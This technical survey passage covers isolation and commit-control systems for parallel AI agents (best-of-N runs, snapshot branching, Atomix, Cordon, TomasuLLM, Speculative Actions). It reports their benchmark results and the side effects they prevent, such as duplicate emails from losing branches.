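Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, used virtual machines for best-of-N selection. Their agent attempted each task ten times from the same starting state. A model described what changed between the screenshots before and after each action, and a judge used these descriptions to choose a run. On 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 62.6% of the time on average with one run and 69.9% with ten. Choosing among five runs by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score to 72.6%, about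 the same as the human score of 72.4%.

The judge's choice mattered in the 159 tasks where GPT-5's ten runs included at least one success and one failure. The judge chose a successful run 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's tests, and 92.8% after people checked the cases the tests had marked as failures. Each run cost $0.72 and took about 15 minutes. Running ten in parallel saves time but still costs more than $7 per task.

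All this requires the runs to be independent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that runs on a user's live desktop could interfere with one another, and that even separate virtual machines don't prevent this if the runs share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. If ten runs log in to the same shop account and each adds a printer to the cart, the cart may end up with ten printers. A run that starts a little later may find a printer already there and stop, while another may remove printers it takes for duplicates. The judge then compares runs that have affected one another, and any extra printers stay in the cart even after the other nine virtual machines are deleted.

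The benchmark result provides little evidence about such tasks. Following common practice, the researchers left out eight OSWorld tasks that require a Google Drive login, which are among the most likely to involve a shared account. The gain of 7.3 points is good evidence for best-of-N on isolated machines, but an operator shouldn't expect the same gain, or the same safety, from ten runs that share one inbox.

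Ten complete runs also repeat a lot of work. *Parallel Environments for Agents* (Tan, Zhang and Zaharia, 2026) presents ParallelEnv, a system that saves unchangeable snapshots of a container or virtual machine as the agent works and can start new branches from any of them. An agent that has spent 20 minutes installing a program and finding a bug can try four fixes from that point without repeating that work. ParallelEnv solved 48% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, 15 percentage points more than single-path runs with the same computing budget.

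### Trying each action in a copy first

An operator can also copy the machine at every step, as *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* describes. Before each action, the system saves the main machine's memory and disk and loads them into three other virtual machines. Each copy carries out a different candidate action and may continue for another step or two. A judge compares the resulting screenshots, and the main machine then performs only the first action of the winning copy.

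The copies were accurate: of the 237,709 states the researchers compared, 0.97% differed between a copy and the main machine. They examined about 40 of these mismatches. Roughly 70% came from changes to web pages, such as different advertisements, and the rest came from programs behaving differently, such as an installation taking longer in the copy.

Copying at every step takes a lot of computing resources, however. Each task needs four virtual machines instead of one, and the system makes three full copies of the disk and memory at each step. The benefit was small when the agent also had a tutorial for its task. One model solved 57.4% of tasks by choosing among candidate actions without previews and at most 58.0% with them. Without tutorials, previews added up to 4.2 percentage points. These figures measure completed tasks, not prevented damage, so a preview might still be worthwhile before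 an action that could delete a company's records.

The changing advertisements also show that the copies were connected to the live web. If a candidate action is to click "Send" in a real email account, the copy sends the email before the judge compares the candidates. If the judge then chooses that action, the main machine sends the email again. Previewing such an action in a connected copy is worse than not previewing it. The operator would have to disconnect the copies or give them a fake email service, which can't show how the real recipient would respond.

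### Merging copies

In delegation, the orchestrator needs the work from all the copies, so it has to merge their work. BranchFS can't do this yet. Its developers plan to start by merging branches that changed different files, and then to detect conflicts between branches that changed the same file.

Programmers usually merge two branches with version-control software, which compares each branch with the version they both started from. The software accepts any change made in only one branch and reports a conflict if both branches changed the same lines. It does not detect contradictory assumptions between the branches.

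Suppose a shop's bills leave out a 10% tax. Worker A adds the tax in the function that totals an order. In a separate copy of the code, worker B adds 10% to the function's result on the invoice page. In each copy, a $100 order correctly comes to $110. The workers edited different files, so the merge succeeds, but the merged code adds the tax twice and bills the customer $121.

Each copy is correct on its own, so testing them separately can't reveal this error. The orchestrator has to test the merged version before it goes live. If it adds one branch at a time and tests after each, it also learns which branch caused the failure. Ten branches then require ten rounds of testing, and a worker whose branch fails has to revise it while later branches wait. Cognition's single-writer rule avoids the merge but prevents workers from writing in parallel.

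Merging is even harder for data that isn't stored as lines of text. BranchFS copies whole files, and a small database is often a single file. Two workers that update different customers' records would therefore change the same file, and keeping either version would lose the other worker's update. A merge tool would have to combine the two versions record by record.

Copies don't eliminate conflicts between workers, but they give the orchestrator a chance to catch a mistake like the double tax before any customer gets a bill.

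### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

Nobody can give a worker a private copy of an airline's booking system or a customer's inbox. Atomix therefore lets workers use the real services but holds irreversible actions until it is safe to commit them. To decide when that is, it groups related calls into a transaction and follows four steps.

Suppose worker A is moving a customer's hotel stay from Thursday to Friday. Worker B starts slightly later and has to email the customer the arrival date.

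1. Atomix records what each transaction reads and changes. It gives A's transaction the number 5 and B's the number 6. B reads the reservation, which still shows Thursday, and writes its email. Atomix holds the email and tells B that the message is in a queue.
2. When B has no unfinished calls, the orchestrator seals B's transaction, which closes the list of reads and effects. If B then tries to add another, Atomix cancels the transaction, because checking an incomplete list could miss a conflict.
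3. Atomix waits for earlier work on the same reservation. It keeps a progress marker for each resource, and the orchestrator may move the reservation's marker to 6 only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches the reservation has finished. B's transaction therefore has to wait for A's.
4. If A's transaction has changed the date to Friday, B's read is stale, so Atomix deletes the email and B tries again. If A's transaction failed and the stay is still on Thursday, B's transaction commits and Atomix sends the email.

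In symbols, a transaction T with number e(T) can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed,

where frontier(r) is the progress marker for r. Because each resource has its own marker, a slow booking at another hotel doesn't delay B. In sampling, every branch is a separate transaction, and the orchestrator commits the winner and aborts the others.

Atomix depends on the orchestrator to move the markers correctly. In tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, moving a marker too early made transactions commit in the wrong order in all 200 trials, and never moving it left all 200 stuck. A worker that hangs can also hold up other workers that need the same reservation until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

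### What the Atomix tests show

In the email test, workers prepared 500 messages in transactions that then had to be cancelled. Each of the five reasons for cancelling, such as a failed tool, a losing branch or a stale read, applied to 100 messages. The table shows how many of these emails each method sent anyway.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
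| Atomix with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix also sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid transactions, so it didn't succeed merely by blocking everything. Compensation did badly because it starts after the email has gone out. Restarting from a checkpoint sent invalid emails when a tool failed or timed out, because the restarted worker made the same call again.

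Two older methods also sent no invalid emails after the researchers adapted them to the email tool. The benefit therefore came from holding the email back, which other software can also do. Atomix's advantage was that it needed about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 to 50 for the other two.

"Invalid" here means that the email belonged to a cancelled transaction. Atomix doesn't check whether an email is true, polite or addressed to the right person, so if the orchestrator chooses a bad draft, Atomix will still send it. In another test, it committed all 22 transactions whose content was wrong. When the researchers added a separate check of the content, it committed none of them.

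The researchers also counted the stray emails sent by losing branches, running 200 trials each with 2, 4, 8 and 16 branches. Methods that didn't hold emails back sent one for every losing branch, for totals of 200, 600, 1,400 and 3,000. Atomix sent none in any of the trials. This is the strongest evidence that losing branches can be discarded as easily as unused samples, at least when the action can wait until the end and its tool is labeled correctly.

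The results for fault recovery were weaker. In the retail tasks with injected faults, Atomix completed 17 of 30 runs cleanly (57%) and checkpoints completed 16 (53%), a statistical tie. In a test that combined faults with four agents competing over the same orders and sending confirmations, Atomix completed 65% of runs without any error, compared with 25% for checkpoints. Three other methods scored 62% or 63%, so Atomix had no clear lead over them, and about a third of its runs still went wrong.

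Atomix also relies on developers to describe their tools correctly, and some mistakes are much worse than others. The researchers introduced four kinds of mistake and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in a tool's description | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists more resources than the tool touches | No errors, though other workers may wait |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
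| Gives the wrong type of effect | 17 irreversible effects released wrongly |
| Leaves out the compensating action | 35 effects left behind, with an alert |

A developer who is unsure should therefore list too much. No such safe choice exists for a tool whose effects the developer doesn't know.

Even with correct descriptions, Atomix can't send two emails as a single step. If a transaction has to notify both a hotel and a customer, Atomix sends one message and then the other. If the second fails permanently, only the first recipient has been notified. Atomix records which message went out, but someone has to resolve the mismatch.

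### What other systems allow before the commit

Three other systems draw the line between early and delayed actions in different places.

| System | Allowed before the commit | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Reversible actions on real services; file changes in a private area | Emails, transfers and other irreversible actions |
| Cordon | Changes to a private copy of local files | All actions that reach the outside world |
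| TomasuLLM | Guessed commands in a copied sandbox, if it can trace their effects | Network sends, service restarts, guessed edits |
| Speculative Actions | Guessed actions with no visible effect, or with one it can reverse | Irreversible actions |

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) holds back more than Atomix does. It puts a worker's file changes in a private copy and its outward actions in an outbox, then checks the task as a whole when the worker finishes. Suppose a worker investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message for colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but Cordon records that the message came from a summary of a file containing a secret, so it can block the message even if the password no longer appears in its original form.

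Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45. Defenses modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a risk nobody had thought of. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

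Cordon was also better than version control at removing local changes. After a failed task, an ordinary Git reset left a median of 73 differences from the original files, because Git ignores files it doesn't track, while Cordon left none. One Git command may therefore not be enough to clean up after a rejected branch.

A worker with Atomix can hold a refundable airline seat while it looks for a hotel. Cordon's stricter rule keeps the seat request in the outbox, and the seat may be gone by the time Cordon releases the request. But holding seats for nine losing branches keeps other travelers from booking them. Which system is safer depends on whether losing the seat or blocking it does more damage. Neither system can guarantee much for a tool whose effects it can't observe, and Cordon can only log such actions for someone to review or repair.

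*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to speed up programming agents. While an agent waits for a command to finish, a smaller model guesses the agent's next command, and TomasuLLM runs it in a copy-on-write sandbox. If the agent then requests that exact command, TomasuLLM checks that the files the command read haven't changed and that its output and effects are still valid before returning the result. If the guess was wrong, TomasuLLM discards the sandbox.

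Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 checks by TomasuLLM and found none that wrongly accepted a result. TomasuLLM also caught all 20 hidden dependencies they planted, such as a file that changed after a command had read it. Agents finished 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast, but used about 2.1 seconds of extra computing for every second saved. Copying a sandbox took 0.08 seconds for a command that only reads, but 3 to 5.5 seconds for a test that needs its own data. Guessing ahead is therefore worthwhile for long tests but rarely for quick reads.

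*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues) also uses a fast model to guess the next step, but relies mainly on choosing safe actions. While a customer is typing, the system might look up whether an order qualifies for a return. It guessed 22% to 38% of such calls correctly, and a wrong lookup changes nothing. The researchers would also allow actions whose effects can be repaired with a refund or replacement if the guess is wrong. That protection is much weaker, because a refund compensates for the action but doesn't undo it.

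In one experiment, Ye and colleagues deliberately let guesses take effect. A fast model adjusted an operating-system setting every second, and a slower, more careful model replaced its choice every 10 to 15 seconds. The slowest 5% of requests took at least 37.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 54.0 milliseconds when the careful model worked alone. No rollback was necessary because each new setting fully replaced the old one. Delays that users suffered under a bad setting could not be undone, but waiting for the careful model would have left them with a worse setting for longer.

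### One email from ten drafts

A small example shows how much risk these methods remove. An orchestrator assigns ten workers to answer a customer's complaint about a late parcel, so that it can send the best reply. Suppose each email that leaves the company has a 1% chance of doing harm, for example by promising a refund that the company doesn't owe.

| Arrangement | Emails that leave the company | Expected harmful emails |
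|---|---|---|
| One worker writes and sends a reply | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ten workers each send a reply | 10 | 0.10 |
| Ten workers have separate files but a live email account | 10 | 0.10 |
| Ten workers write drafts and the system sends one | 1 | 0.01 |
| Each worker emails the warehouse first, then the system sends one reply | 11 | 0.11 |
| The orchestrator emails the warehouse once, then the system sends one reply | 2 | 0.02 |

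Copying the workers' files makes no difference here, because the inbox is outside the copies. Holding the emails back and sending only one reduces ten chances of harm to one, the same as for a single worker, while the company can still choose among ten drafts. One chance remains because the job is to send an email. It stays at 1% if the selector ignores harm. A good selector can lower it, and one that picks a harmful draft whenever there is one raises it to 9.6%.

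The warehouse rows cover workers that need a delivery date from a real person before they can write a reply. If all ten workers ask, the system must send ten questions before it can compare any drafts. The orchestrator can avoid nine of them by asking once and sharing the answer, but only if it predicts that all ten workers will need the same fact. If it doesn't, it could pause the workers at their first question, check whether the questions match, and send only one if they do.

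Some of these questions can't be shared, because workers that propose different solutions may need different information. One may have to ask whether the warehouse can send a replacement, and another whether a courier can collect the parcel. The orchestrator then has to either choose between approaches before it knows whether they work or accept that several real messages will be sent to produce one reply.

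The figures also assume that the email tool is labelled correctly. If there is a 5% chance that a developer has wrongly marked it as reversible, the average number of replies sent rises only from 1 to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, but the customer gets all ten whenever the label is wrong. Before giving the tool to ten workers, the operator can check for this mistake by having one worker send a message to a test address, cancelling the transaction and checking that nothing arrives.
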